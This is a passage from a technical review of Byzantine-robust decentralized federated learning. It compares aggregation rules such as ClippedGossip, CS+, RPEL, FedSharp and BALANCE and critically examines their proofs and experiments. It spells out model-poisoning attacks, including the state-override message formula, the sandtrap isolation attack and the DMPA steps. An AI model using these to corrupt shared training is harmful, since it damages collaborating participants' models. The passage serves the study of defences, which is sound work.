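In both cases, clique A receives zeros from one neighbouring clique and ones from another, and cannot distinguish the real one from the fake. It must produce the same output both times, so its error is at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only two links for this, out of 93 if each clique has ten nodes.

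The argument depends on nodes not knowing who belongs to the network. With a trusted list of members, they could detect the simulated clique, but He and colleagues consider such a list unrealistic for general networks. They recommend adding random links instead. One more link between the two cliques of ten raises the gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which lowers the bound on the remaining error by a factor of 3.4 if the malicious weight stays the same.

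### What the experiments found

In experiments, He and colleagues compared ClippedGossip with three other robust rules: the trimmed mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the received models), and Mozi, which keeps nearby models that perform well on the node's own data.

On the dumbbell network, the three rules other than ClippedGossip did poorly even without attackers. Clique A trained on the digits 0 to 4 and clique B on 5 to 9, with ten nodes each. After 900 rounds, the averaged model of clique A had an accuracy of only 50% under those three rules, which is the score of a model that recognizes half the digits. Only one node in A receives a model from B, and the rules discard that model as an outlier among the many from A. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging because it shortens differences without discarding them. Adding a second link between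 the cliques sped up ClippedGossip and plain averaging but left the other rules at 50%. All three exceeded 50% only when He and colleagues added the link and also had each node average random pairs of models before applying the rule.

On CIFAR-10 with IID data, again without attackers, each clique's averaged model scored over 80% with the geometric median and the trimmed mean. Averaging the models of all twenty nodes produced one that scored below 30%, because the two cliques had settled on incompatible parameters. He and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to reach consensus, but it would matter little to users who only need a model that works, since each clique had a good one.

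A smaller test isolated the effect of the gap using four honest nodes, two holding the value 0 and two holding 200, with two attackers attached to the middle nodes. ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$, as the theory predicts, and neither $\delta_{\max}$ nor $\gamma$ alone explained it. The rule worked well when this ratio was low, even though the smallest malicious weight tested, 5%, was over a thousand times the limit of $\gamma^2/32$ that the proof allows at the largest gap. That limit is therefore far too pessimistic as a prediction, though the test used the theoretical limit $\tau_i$, which real nodes can't calculate.

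The ring experiment had five honest nodes with IID data. When each node was connected to two attackers, three of the five models it combined, including its own, were honest, and the trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. Adding an eleventh attacker gave one node three malicious neighbours. Training then failed every time under both rules, but ClippedGossip withstood all eleven attackers. Because the data was IID, though, each node could have learned the task by itself, so the result doesn't show that the honest nodes benefited from working together.

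Two less extreme networks each had two attackers and non-IID data. One was a small-world network of ten honest nodes, with a published gap of 0.084. The other was a torus, a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, with a published gap of 0.131. ClippedGossip performed best against all the attacks, including A Little Is Enough and label flipping, and the geometric median came second.

The published gap for the torus, 0.131, doesn't fit the theorem's definition. With Metropolis weights, the nine honest nodes alone have a gap between 0.5 and 0.6. Counting the attackers as honest nodes and attaching each to one of two adjacent nodes gives 0.131, so He and colleagues probably calculated it that way. If so, seven of the nine honest nodes had no malicious neighbour, which makes this a mild test.

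Accuracy fell considerably in a dumbbell network, two cliques joined by a single link, with up to three attackers next to the link. The attackers used the dissensus attack, sending models that cancel the pull of honest neighbours. When the attackers' models had large weights, the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within each clique, a sign that the attackers had in effect cut the link. Each of the paper's training experiments was run only once, so small differences between aggregation rules mean little.

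### How close a rule can come to the limit

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) looks for the exact point at which a network has too many attackers. In the paper, a method is robust if applying it once brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to their original mean, whatever the attackers send.

Their measure of connectivity, the algebraic connectivity $\mu$, plays the same role as the spectral gap. If all links have equal weight, $\mu$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that has each honest node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every link and 0 elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. $\mu$ is 0 if the honest nodes are disconnected, and $h$ if there are $h$ of them and all are linked to each other.

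Let $b$ be the largest number of malicious neighbours of any honest node. Gaucher and colleagues prove that robustness cannot be guaranteed once $b$ reaches $\mu/2$. In a fully connected network, that happens when there are half as many attackers as honest nodes, so a third of all nodes are malicious. This limit was already known for fully connected networks, and the new result extends it to sparse ones.

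They also propose a practical rule, CS₊, which clips the neighbours that differ most from the node, up to a total weight of $2b$. A node has to know an upper bound on $b$, but not who the attackers are. The guarantee for CS₊ holds when $b$ is below $\mu/4$, half the theoretical limit. In a fully connected network, the guarantee covers an attacker share of just under 20%. The theoretical limit there is 33%, and the ClippedGossip proof covers 2.9%.

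The formulas give the following numbers of malicious neighbours for some simple networks of honest nodes:

| Links among the honest nodes | $\mu$ | Most that any method can tolerate | Most that CS₊ is sure to tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, fully connected | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 3 torus | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cliques of 10 joined by one link | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

These are worst-case figures for all networks with the same $\mu$ and $b$, so a particular ring may still withstand a single attacker, but its connectivity doesn't guarantee that it will. In DART, denser networks also did better under untargeted attacks, though those attackers were much weaker than the ones in this analysis.

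With unequal links, $b$ becomes the malicious mixing weight and $\mu$ usually equals the spectral gap $\gamma$, so the two guarantees can be compared directly. CS₊ requires a malicious weight below $\gamma/4$, and the ClippedGossip proof requires one below $\gamma^2/32$. At a spectral gap of 0.35, these limits are 8.8% and 0.38%, and the limit for any method is 17.5%. The 10% that He and colleagues mention is therefore possible in principle, but slightly above what CS₊ guarantees.

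Each round brings the honest nodes closer together but also lets attackers shift their mean a little. These shifts add up, so a guarantee for one round doesn't ensure safety over many. With a tenth of the malicious weight that CS₊ tolerates, the bound on the total squared shift is about half the nodes' initial squared disagreement in a fully connected network. In a ring of ten honest nodes, which needs many more rounds to agree, the bound is about five times the initial squared disagreement. The nodes would still converge, but the bound doesn't rule out their converging on a worse value than many of them started with.

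The limit also depends on where the attackers are. Removing two well-placed nodes may disconnect a network that could lose five others without much effect, so attackers who can choose their positions have a further advantage.

### Choosing new peers at random in every round

A fixed network has bottlenecks that attackers can exploit, and the theory requires the honest nodes to stay well connected when the attackers are removed. El Mrini and colleagues avoid both problems with RPEL, a method that doesn't use a fixed network. In each round, every node requests models from $s$ randomly chosen peers and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Nodes ignore models they didn't request, so attackers can't send bad models to every node in every round.

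The number of attackers a node draws follows the hypergeometric distribution, as in the DART calculations. In a network of 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious, an honest node that draws 15 peers gets 1.5 attackers on average. But 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, and some of those will include many more. El Mrini and colleagues therefore plan for a worst case of seven attackers. Counting the node's own model, attackers then supply 7 of 16 models, or 44%. El Mrini and colleagues call this share the effective adversarial fraction, and it has to stay below one half. The chance that at least one node draws eight or more attackers during the run is about 3%.

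In this setting, the method reached very high accuracy on MNIST against three attacks, and again with 6 attackers among 30 nodes. On CIFAR-10, it reached nearly 75% accuracy with 3 attackers among 20 nodes. Drawing 6 peers worked as well as using all 19. Fixed random networks with the same number of links did worse, especially when they were sparse.

The number of peers each node needs hardly grows with the size of the network. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious, 30 peers per node were enough to keep an honest majority for 200 rounds. By direct calculation, the chance that some node loses its majority at least once is about 7%. The simulation only counted the attackers each node drew and involved no training.

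The mathematical guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. For 100 nodes with 10 attackers, 200 rounds and a 95% chance of success, the formula for a sufficient number of peers gives more than 400, which exceeds the number of nodes. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical conditions can be too demanding in practice, and they used the hypergeometric distribution to choose the number of peers instead.

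The method also requires that any node can reach any other equally easily. That may be realistic for servers on the internet, but not for sensors with short-range radios or vehicles that can only communicate with nearby cars. The limits for fixed networks still apply to devices that can't reach one another. Random draws also don't help against a Sybil attack, since most of the peers a node draws could be the attacker's false identities.

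### Noise makes honest models look suspicious

All the guarantees so far assume that honest models arrive exactly as sent. Many systems add noise to these models, either on purpose or because of poor connections.

A curious neighbour can sometimes reconstruct training data from a node's model, so nodes add random noise to make this harder. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) analyses what happens when every node adds Gaussian noise to its model and then applies a robust rule to the models it receives. It covers the trimmed mean, self-centered clipping and a rule that repeatedly removes the model furthest from the average.

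For each rule, they compare the result with a weighted average of only the honest models. The difference is at most $\rho$ times the distance from that average to the most distant honest model, where $\rho$ is a constant that depends on the rule and the network. Noise increases this distance, which gives attackers room to cause a larger error. Without attackers, averaging would cancel much of the noise. Ye and colleagues conclude that more privacy means less robustness for every rule of this kind, though a rule with a small $\rho$ loses less robustness. Rules that leave all honest nodes with about equal influence also lose less.

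Even slight noise can matter because a model has many parameters. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of a million parameters forms a vector of length 10. He and colleagues used a clipping limit of 1 in most of their MNIST experiments. At that limit, a node would shorten every honest difference to a tenth of its length or less, and most of what remained would be noise.

Radio links add noise without anyone intending it, and then it accumulates as models pass from node to node. Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, studied 100 nodes in a ring, 33 of them malicious, that train one after another. If each transmission adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter, and a node averages $q$ received models before training, the variance in its model settles at about

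$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta h}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature, which measures how strongly training pulls a parameter back to its best value. Training removes some of the old noise at each node, but smaller steps remove less. In the FedSharp experiments, the learning rate fell from 0.03 to about 0.002 over 500 rounds. With $h = 1$ and $q = 1$, the accumulated variance would rise from 17 to about 270 times that of a single transmission. Averaging 33 models would reduce the 270 to 8.

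Noise also gives attackers a new way to get past a loss check. The average of many honest models contains less noise than any one of them, so it has a lower loss. In what Sinha and colleagues call the hidden attack, an attacker sends this average with a large change to a single parameter. A node that picks the model with the lowest loss will often pick the attacker's.

FedSharp first discards models that differ from the median in one parameter far more than in the others. From the rest, it averages the 33 with the lowest loss on the node's own data. It then trains with two extra terms, one to make the model less sensitive to noise and one to keep it close to the average. The comparison was with Basil, an earlier method for rings that keeps only the single model with the lowest loss. These are the accuracies on MNIST under an attack that sends random models:

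| Data | FedSharp | Basil |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 94.8% | 29.4% |
| Non-IID | 93.5% | 35.0% |

Basil rejected all the random models, and it declined in much the same way when the links were noisy but there were no attackers, so the attackers weren't the main cause of its collapse. Under the hidden attack, FedSharp reached 94.9% accuracy with IID data and 93.8% with non-IID data, and the worst honest node was within half a point of those figures. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached only 33 to 49%, but still did better than Basil.

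The comparison favours FedSharp in other ways. Each FedSharp node receives models from the 66 nodes before it and takes five training steps per round, while a Basil node receives ten models and takes one step. Because each node receives models from two thirds of the network, FedSharp's ring is closer to a fully connected network than to the rings in DART, so the results don't show that a sparse ring can withstand 33% attackers. Sinha and colleagues caution that a single run can't establish their smallest lead, which is 33.0% against 31.6% on CIFAR-10 for a version of Basil in which nodes share some of their data.

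## Attacks that exploit access to neighbours' models

A malicious node can exploit the models it receives, or send different models to different neighbours. None of DART's five attacks does either, but Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, designed two that do. One replaces every model in the network with a model of the attacker's choice, and the other cuts a single node off from the rest. Both worked against ClippedGossip, earlier called self-centered clipping.

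Raynal and colleagues conclude that decentralized federated learning can never be more robust than centralized federated learning. Their argument assumes an honest central server, and even then it holds for fully connected networks but not for sparse ones.

### Overriding a model and isolating a node

As in the earlier example of three nodes in a line, an attacker $b$ who knows all the other models that a node averages can set the result exactly. To give node $i$ the model $\theta^*$, the attacker sends

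$$\theta_{b \to i} = \frac{\theta^* - \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}\,\theta_j}{w_{ib}}$$

where the sum includes node $i$'s own model. Suppose the victim holds 1.0, two honest neighbours send 1.4 and 1.8, and all four weights are 1/4. An attacker who wants the victim to end up at 0 sends −4.2, because 1.0 + 1.4 + 1.8 − 4.2 = 0. Other neighbours hold different sets of models, so the attacker calculates a separate message for each of them. A CFL client could override the server's average in the same way, but the protocol doesn't show it the other clients' updates.

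*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) introduced the state-override attack to steal training data. The attack replaced a victim's model with parameters that made the victim's next update reveal the images it had trained on.

In the sandtrap attack, the attacker's target is the victim's own model. In the example, the attacker sends −0.2, and the victim ends the round at 1.0, as if it had no neighbours. The attack is in effect the dissensus attack directed at one node. The attacker sends its other neighbours a combination of honest models that excludes the victim's, so their training continues.

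### Tests against clipping

Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks on MNIST with eight honest nodes and one attacker, and divided the data by digit. They used a 3 × 3 torus, where the attacker has four neighbours, and a dumbbell, where it has two. Every node applied clipping, which limits how far each neighbour's model can move it. The table gives the percentage accuracy after 300 rounds with the theoretical clipping limit, which real nodes can't calculate, and with a fixed limit of 1.

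| Network | Attack and nodes measured | Theoretical limit | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | None | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| | State-override, all honest nodes | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| | Sandtrap, victim | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| | Sandtrap, other honest nodes | 62.1 | 49.4 |
| Dumbbell | None | 62.6 | 80.8 |
| | State-override, all honest nodes | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| | Sandtrap, victim | 23.5 | 9.0 |
| | Sandtrap, other honest nodes | 43.3 | 35.3 |

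The state-override target was a model with every parameter set to zero, which gives all ten digits the same score. Its 9.8% accuracy is what always answering "0" would score, since 980 of the 10,000 test images are zeros.

Clipping slowed the attack, but all honest models still reached the target within 150 rounds. In the dumbbell with the theoretical clipping limit, the squared distance between the attacker's neighbours and the target fell from 82 (a distance of about 9) to 1 in 30 rounds. With a fixed limit of 1 and a mixing weight of 1/5, an attacker can move a neighbour by 0.2 per round, so it would need about 45 rounds to cover a distance of 9 if nothing pulled the neighbour back.

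The attack pushed honest models apart, which raised the theoretical limit because that limit grows with the distance between them. The higher limit made the override faster. Early in training, the limit was up to 1,000 times higher than without an attack.

The all-zero model is an unusually easy target. When every parameter is zero, the hidden units output zero, so normal training changes only the biases of the last layer. Training at honest nodes therefore does little to move their models away from zero once they are close to it. A target that works normally except for a chosen error would probably be harder to reach, because training on honest data would keep correcting that error. The tests show that one attacker can destroy every model, but not that it can install any model it chooses.

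The sandtrap victim scored about as well as a node would on its own. If nine nodes split ten digits evenly, each has data for roughly one digit, and a model trained on one digit scores about 10%. With IID data, the victim could learn all ten digits alone and would lose much less accuracy. The other nodes in the dumbbell lost accuracy because the victim was the bridge between them. With the theoretical limit, the three nodes on its side scored 35.8% and the four on the far side 48.8%, close to each group's share of the digits.

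The tests by Raynal and colleagues fall outside the proof for ClippedGossip, although they state that the tests meet all the rule's assumptions and conclude that it does not provide the promised robustness. The proof covers a malicious weight of at most 3.1% around any node, even in a perfectly connected network, and the attacker's weight at each of its neighbours was about 20%. The later analysis by Gaucher and colleagues suggests that any other rule would have lacked a guarantee too. The eight honest nodes of the torus have an algebraic connectivity $\mu$ of 2, so a single malicious neighbour reaches the limit of $\mu/2$, and the dumbbell is well past the limit.

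The attacker also saw more messages than its position in the network allowed. To override node $i$ exactly, it has to see every model that node $i$ receives. In the torus, each of the attacker's neighbours has two neighbours that the attacker isn't linked to, so Raynal and colleagues gave the attacker all messages in the network, an assumption they call very unlikely in practice. This assumption matters less under clipping, because an attacker who knows only the victim's model can still push it towards the target by the full clipping limit.

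### Is DFL always less robust than CFL?

Raynal and colleagues base their claim on four advantages that a malicious node has in DFL over a malicious client in CFL:

- It has more influence on its neighbours if the network is sparse.
- It can attack one node and spare the rest, as in the sandtrap.
- It can send different messages to different neighbours.
- It sees individual models instead of one average, and in many protocols it can choose its neighbours and so connect to everyone.

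For a fully connected network, the argument is sound if the server is honest and everyone uses the same aggregation rule. An attacker can reproduce any attack a CFL client could make by sending the same message to every node, and it also has other options. DFL can therefore be no more robust than CFL. This is consistent with DART's finding that the two behave alike, because DART's attackers used none of those other options.

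Raynal and colleagues go further and claim that fully connected DFL is strictly less robust than CFL. They base this on a test with plain averaging, where a DFL attacker sends each node its own model back with a little noise, while a CFL attacker sends the server a noisy average of the honest models. Accuracy fell further in DFL. The noise contributed almost nothing to this, since it changed each parameter of a message by at most 0.0005. The attacks differ mainly in that the DFL attacker doubles the weight of each node's own model, while the CFL attacker repeats the average. The test does show that sending nodes separate messages can cause harm that a single message can't. But when they repeated it with clipping or the geometric median, the attack failed, and fully connected DFL and CFL scored almost the same.

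The argument doesn't carry over to sparse networks, where an attacker can't send a message to every node and so can't reproduce a CFL attack that reaches everyone in one round. It influences fewer nodes, but each of them more strongly. For example, if one of ten nodes is an attacker that can shift its message by at most $v$, it can move all nine honest nodes by $v/10$ in CFL. In a ring with weights of 1/3, it can move two of them by $v/3$ and doesn't move the others in that round. The average movement is $0.1v$ in CFL but only $0.074v$ in the ring. The ring is therefore less robust when measured by the worst-affected node, but more robust when measured by the average.

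Raynal and colleagues judge robustness by the worst node, writing that DFL is only as robust as its least protected user. They also directly tested how network density affects the dissensus attack, using nine nodes with plain averaging. The honest models drifted furthest apart in a ring, less when each honest node had four honest neighbours, and least when all honest nodes were linked to each other. However, the attacker had the same number of links in every test, whereas in a real fully connected network it would be linked to every other node.

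Assuming an honest server excludes the worst case for CFL. Pasquini and colleagues call a malicious server the strongest active attacker possible, because it can set every client's model in a single round. A fair comparison would have to weigh the chance of someone taking over the server against the chance of someone taking over a well-connected node, and Raynal and colleagues don't attempt this.

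### The price of narrowing the gap

According to Raynal and colleagues, the gap to CFL narrows only if the network becomes denser, which reduces efficiency and users' freedom to choose their neighbours. In a fully connected network, the number of models sent per round grows with the square of the number of nodes. With 100 nodes, the network sends 9,900 models per round, while a CFL server receives 100 and sends 100 back.

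A denser network gives each node less weight, which limits an attacker's influence, but it also lets the attacker see more models. In a fully connected network, every node sees all the models, which an exact override requires. Pasquini and colleagues found the same conflict for privacy. In sparse networks, a model reveals more about its owner's data, while in dense ones, attackers can combine more models to reconstruct that data.

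In their view, robust aggregation doesn't remove the gap, because a server can apply any rule that a node can, and it also sees every model.

### Does robustness prevent learning?

*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024; published at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) extends the criticism of clipping to robust rules in general. It argues that a node can't learn from others without accepting some risk of manipulation, whether or not there is a server.

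Distance-based aggregation rules, such as clipping and Krum, accept a neighbour's model if it is close enough to a reference. If a node could choose a reference and threshold that made the rule accept every good model and reject every bad one, it could generate models until the rule accepted one. It would then have a good model without its neighbours' help. A node that needs its neighbours therefore can't have a perfect distance-based rule.

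The proof assumes that the node has unlimited computing time to search for a good model. In practice, recognizing a good model can be far easier than finding one, so a node could still save a lot of work by collaborating. The proof also covers only perfect separation, and a node may gain from its neighbours even if its rule sometimes accepts a harmful model, as long as the damage stays small.

Raynal and Troncoso's experiments show this trade-off. They ran the state-override attack on MNIST in a fully connected network of 20 nodes, two of them malicious, for 50 rounds with clipping. With a clipping limit of 0.5, the attackers made little progress, but honest nodes learned nothing even without an attack. With a limit of 5, honest nodes learned quickly without an attack, but under attack their models ended up almost at the target. A limit of 1 gave intermediate results both with and without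 an attack. With non-IID data, nodes under attack learned nothing, whether they used clipping or either of two server-based rules.

Choosing the limit automatically didn't solve the problem. When each node calculated its limit from the distances to its neighbours' models, the dissensus attack nearly tripled the limit, so it constrained the attackers less.

The second kind of rule tests each model's behaviour on the node's own data, as Sentinel's loss check does. Raynal and Troncoso prove that the better a node's data let it judge other models, the less it can learn from them. In an MNIST test with ten honest nodes, they counted an update as harmful if it failed the rule's own check on the complete dataset. A node with 10% of the training data wrongly accepted 31.5% of harmful updates under one rule and 36.9% under another. These updates all came from honest nodes, and many may have been only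 slightly harmful and so hard to judge. An attack that ruins a model would be easier to detect, but an attacker could look for errors that the node's data don't cover.

Raynal and Troncoso tested manipulation in two practical tasks. In the first, predicting diabetes with ten participants, two of them malicious, the attacked models learned to answer "no diabetes" for every patient. Their 32% error rate equalled the best result in the study that Raynal and Troncoso were reproducing. Since that study did no better than a model that always answers "no diabetes", the test would be more convincing with a run without attackers for comparison. In the second task, steering a car from photographs, the attacked models turned too little or not at all. Their steering error was more than twice the published figure, but part of the increase may come from shorter training, because Raynal and Troncoso trained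 for 300 rounds instead of 3,000.

Raynal and Troncoso conclude that these rules are unsuitable for medicine and autonomous driving. Their theorems show that some risk remains but not how large it is, so they can't establish whether it is too high for these uses. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) examines the drawbacks of robust rules when nobody attacks. It proves limits on how fast training can converge under such rules, and these limits also show a tension between robustness and accuracy.

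### DMPA: reversing the attackers' own models

The Zurich group behind DART published *DMPA*, an attack for DFL (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025). Several malicious nodes cooperate in the attack, but they have access only to one another's models. Unlike the state-override attack, DMPA doesn't directly use the models that neighbours send, and its calculation doesn't depend on the topology, so it would work the same way in CFL.

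The attackers train normally in each round and then share their models. According to the published pseudocode, they continue as follows:

1. For each parameter, they subtract the attackers' average, which leaves the differences between their models.
2. They calculate how strongly these differences correlate from one parameter to another. The principal eigenvector $y$ of the correlation matrix gives the main direction in which the attackers' models vary together.
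3. They project each model $u$ onto that direction, which gives $p = (y \cdot u)\,y$. This is the angle bias vector.
4. They reverse the model and add the vector, which gives $-u + p$.
5. They average the results. Each attacker keeps its own values for the 10% of parameters that are largest in its original model and uses the average for the rest.

For example, if a model has two parameters, $u = (3, 1)$, and $y$ points equally along both, then $p = (2, 2)$ and the result is $(-1, 1)$. This removes the part of the model along $y$ and reverses the sign of the rest. In a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, $y$ is one direction among many, so the attackers would probably send something close to their reversed models.

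The paper's equations multiply the matrices in a different order from the pseudocode, so the equations compare whole models rather than parameters. Comparing models would be much easier to compute, since a table of correlations between parameters would have over 50 billion entries for a network the size of DART's MNIST model. But it could also make $p$ nearly equal to what the attackers' models have in common, which would make the message close to zero instead of reversed. Anyone who wants to repeat the attack would need the original code.

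The experiments used the same datasets, fixed topologies and numbers of nodes and rounds as DART, again with IID data. They tested plain averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean as aggregation rules. Feng and colleagues compared DMPA with three earlier attacks, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum. Min-Max and Min-Sum push a model as far as they can while keeping its distance from honest models within the range of distances between honest models. In these experiments, all three earlier attacks used only the attackers' own models for their estimates.

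The main comparison has 40% attackers. These are some of the average F1-scores of honest nodes in the fully connected network, in percent, where a lower score means a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | DMPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain averaging | 82.5 | 82.6 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| | Krum | 87.4 | 81.1 | 88.6 | 1.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Plain averaging | 89.6 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 86.1 |
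| | Krum | 87.5 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 67.5 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 1.7 |
| | Median | 41.1 | 67.9 | 70.7 | 4.5 |
| | Krum | 23.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 57.0 |

In Feng and colleagues' results, models score lowest under DMPA in 26 of the 36 combinations of dataset, topology and rule, although they write that this holds in every case. In 14 of those 26, DMPA leads the best earlier attack by less than 4 points. The large margins, up to 80 points, come mostly from Krum on the two greyscale datasets and from the other rules on CIFAR-10. DMPA is sometimes clearly weaker than another attack, as with Krum on CIFAR-10, which scores 57% under DMPA but 23% under A Little Is Enough.

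The small leads may be due to chance. In a ring, the median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are the same rule, yet their CIFAR-10 scores differ by 1 to 5 points, depending on the attack. This gives a rough idea of how much results vary between identical experiments in this study.

Krum probably collapses on the greyscale datasets because the attackers' models are so similar to one another. The standard version of Krum adds up a model's distances to the $n - f - 2$ models closest to it, where $f$ is the number of attackers it expects. With ten nodes and $f = 5$, the sum covers only three other models, so for each of DMPA's four malicious models it can consist entirely of distances to the other three. With $f = 4$, the sum would include at least one honest model, which should reveal the attack if the malicious models are far from the honest ones. Feng and colleagues don't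 report which value of $f$ they used.

Another test varied the share of attackers from 10% to 60%. In the reported results, DMPA was usually the strongest attack, and it did more damage to more complex models, such as the one used for CIFAR-10.

### Optimized attacks compared with random noise

Many benchmarks, including DART, use random noise to represent model poisoning. Noise can do more damage than DMPA. With 30% attackers and plain averaging in the fully connected network, DART's noise reduced the F1-score to 15.4% on MNIST and 1.8% on FashionMNIST. DMPA with 40% attackers left those scores at 80.2% and 86.1%. The comparison is only approximate, because the two papers used similar set-ups but different software, and the DMPA study didn't test noise. Still, the gap is far too large to come from small differences in set-up, and DART's noise was probably large enough to explain it.

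Optimized attacks are useful mainly because they get past defences. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura et al., 2022) explains how the A Little Is Enough attack chooses the size of its change so that some honest models are expected to lie further from the average than the malicious ones. A filter that rejects the malicious models for their distance would therefore also reject honest ones. With ten nodes, four of them malicious, the attack shifts each parameter by 0.43 standard deviations.

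Small changes to a model can still do damage if they are always in the same direction, because they add up, while changes in random directions mostly cancel out. If four attackers each shift the model by an amount $a$ in each of ten rounds, the total shift is $40a$ in a single direction, but typically only $\sqrt{40}\,a$, or about $6.3a$, in random directions. These totals leave out the honest participants' training, which reduces both.

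In CFL, how robust a defence appears can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *DP2Guard* (2025) compared several rules on MNIST with 40% attackers, including FLTrust and Multi-Krum, which averages several of the models that Krum would rank highest. Under label flipping, a crude attack, the two rules reached almost the same accuracy, 94.6% for FLTrust and 94.0% for Multi-Krum. Under the optimized attack that Fang and colleagues developed, FLTrust stayed at 93.4% while Multi-Krum fell to 74.3%.

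A defence that passes tests against known optimized attacks can still fail against a new one. Centered clipping, the server-based predecessor of the rule in ClippedGossip, had done well against the A Little Is Enough attack. Özfatura and colleagues then designed an attack based on the server's reference point for clipping. The attack reduced accuracy by up to 33% in their image classification tests.

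Withstanding random noise therefore shows little more than that a defence can reject outliers. Part of the evidence for Sentinel, its steady scores under DART's noise, is limited in this way. Feng and colleagues didn't test DMPA against Sentinel or Voyager, although their group built both. Sentinel might well reject DMPA's models, because a reversed model should do badly on a node's own data, but nobody has shown this.

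Attackers can also adapt over time, which fixed noise doesn't represent. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious clients that send honest updates in some rounds to gain trust. Sentinel could be vulnerable to this because it averages each neighbour's loss over all rounds so far. Suppose a node's own average loss is 0.2, and an attacker sends models with a loss of 0.2 for nine rounds, then one with a loss of 4. The attacker's average rises to only 0.58, which gives the last model a weight of 0.15 before normalization. The same model would have had a weight of almost zero if the attacker had sent it in the first round.

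## BALANCE: comparing each received model with one's own

A node can reject suspicious models by comparing each model it receives with the one it has just trained itself, without knowing its neighbours' history or trusting a majority of them. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a rule called BALANCE on this comparison in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. In their standard tests, no attack raised the worst honest node's error by more than three percentage points. However, most of those attacks sent models that were very far from the honest ones, and BALANCE did much worse in later tests with subtler backdoors.

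### The acceptance test

In round $t$ of $T$, node $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model if

$$\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert \le \beta\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two models, and $\lVert \theta_i \rVert$ is the length of the node's own model, treated as a vector. The starting factor $\beta$ (γ in the paper) sets how far away a received model may be at first, and $\kappa$ sets how fast this limit shrinks. A received model can fail the test because it points in a different direction or because it is much too large or small.

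Fang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, so the limit falls over training from 30% of the length of the node's own model to 11%. Gabrielli and Tolomei, who retested the rule in 2026, used 1.5 and 0.5, so their limit falls only from 150% to 91%. At 30%, a model as long as the node's own passes only if the angle between them is below about 17 degrees. Above 100%, even a model with every parameter set to zero passes, because its distance from the node's model equals the length of the node's model. With the looser setting, a node would accept the all-zero model for the first 81% of training.

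The node then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{|S_i|} \sum_{j \in S_i} \theta_j$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of accepted neighbours and $\alpha$ is the weight of the node's own model, which was 0.5 in the 2024 tests. Suppose a node holds 1.0 and receives 1.2 and 9.0 in the first round. The limit is 0.3, so it accepts 1.2, rejects 9.0 and ends up at 1.1. With the last round's limit of 0.11, it would reject 1.2 as well. The formula is undefined when a node rejects everything, but presumably the node then keeps its own model.

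BALANCE gives the accepted neighbours' models a fixed total weight, so rejecting an honest model gives more weight to any malicious model that is accepted. Suppose this total is 50% and a node has ten neighbours, two of them malicious. If the node accepts all ten models, the attackers supply 10% of its new model. If it wrongly rejects six of the eight honest ones, the attackers supply 25%.

### When a node's own model is a good reference

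As with FLTrust in DFL, a node's reference is the model it has just trained, so it can get one without a server or shared dataset, and no attacker can directly replace it. Honest neighbours' models should be close to this reference if all nodes started from the same parameters and have averaged their models ever since. Like Sentinel, BALANCE doesn't need most of a node's neighbours to be honest, and the node doesn't need to know how many are malicious.

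A node's own model is a less useful reference early in training if the nodes start from different parameters. Two independently drawn random models of equal length are almost at right angles, so they are about 1.41 lengths apart. With a limit of 0.3 lengths, every node would reject every neighbour's model and train alone. Yet Fang and colleagues report errors of 10 to 11% on MNIST with different initial models, compared with 29% for nodes that train alone. Either the initial models were much more alike than independent random ones, or the code differs from the published rule.

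Very different data cause a similar problem, because the neighbour whose unusual data could improve a node's model the most is also the most likely to have a model too far from the node's own to be accepted. Fang and colleagues found that errors rise if $\kappa$ is too large, because nodes start rejecting honest models, or if $\beta$ is too large, because they may accept malicious ones. Outside an experiment, it isn't easy to tell which of the two is happening. On moving devices with non-IID data, BALANCE's accuracy collapsed under attack, which *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) attributes to brittle distance thresholds.

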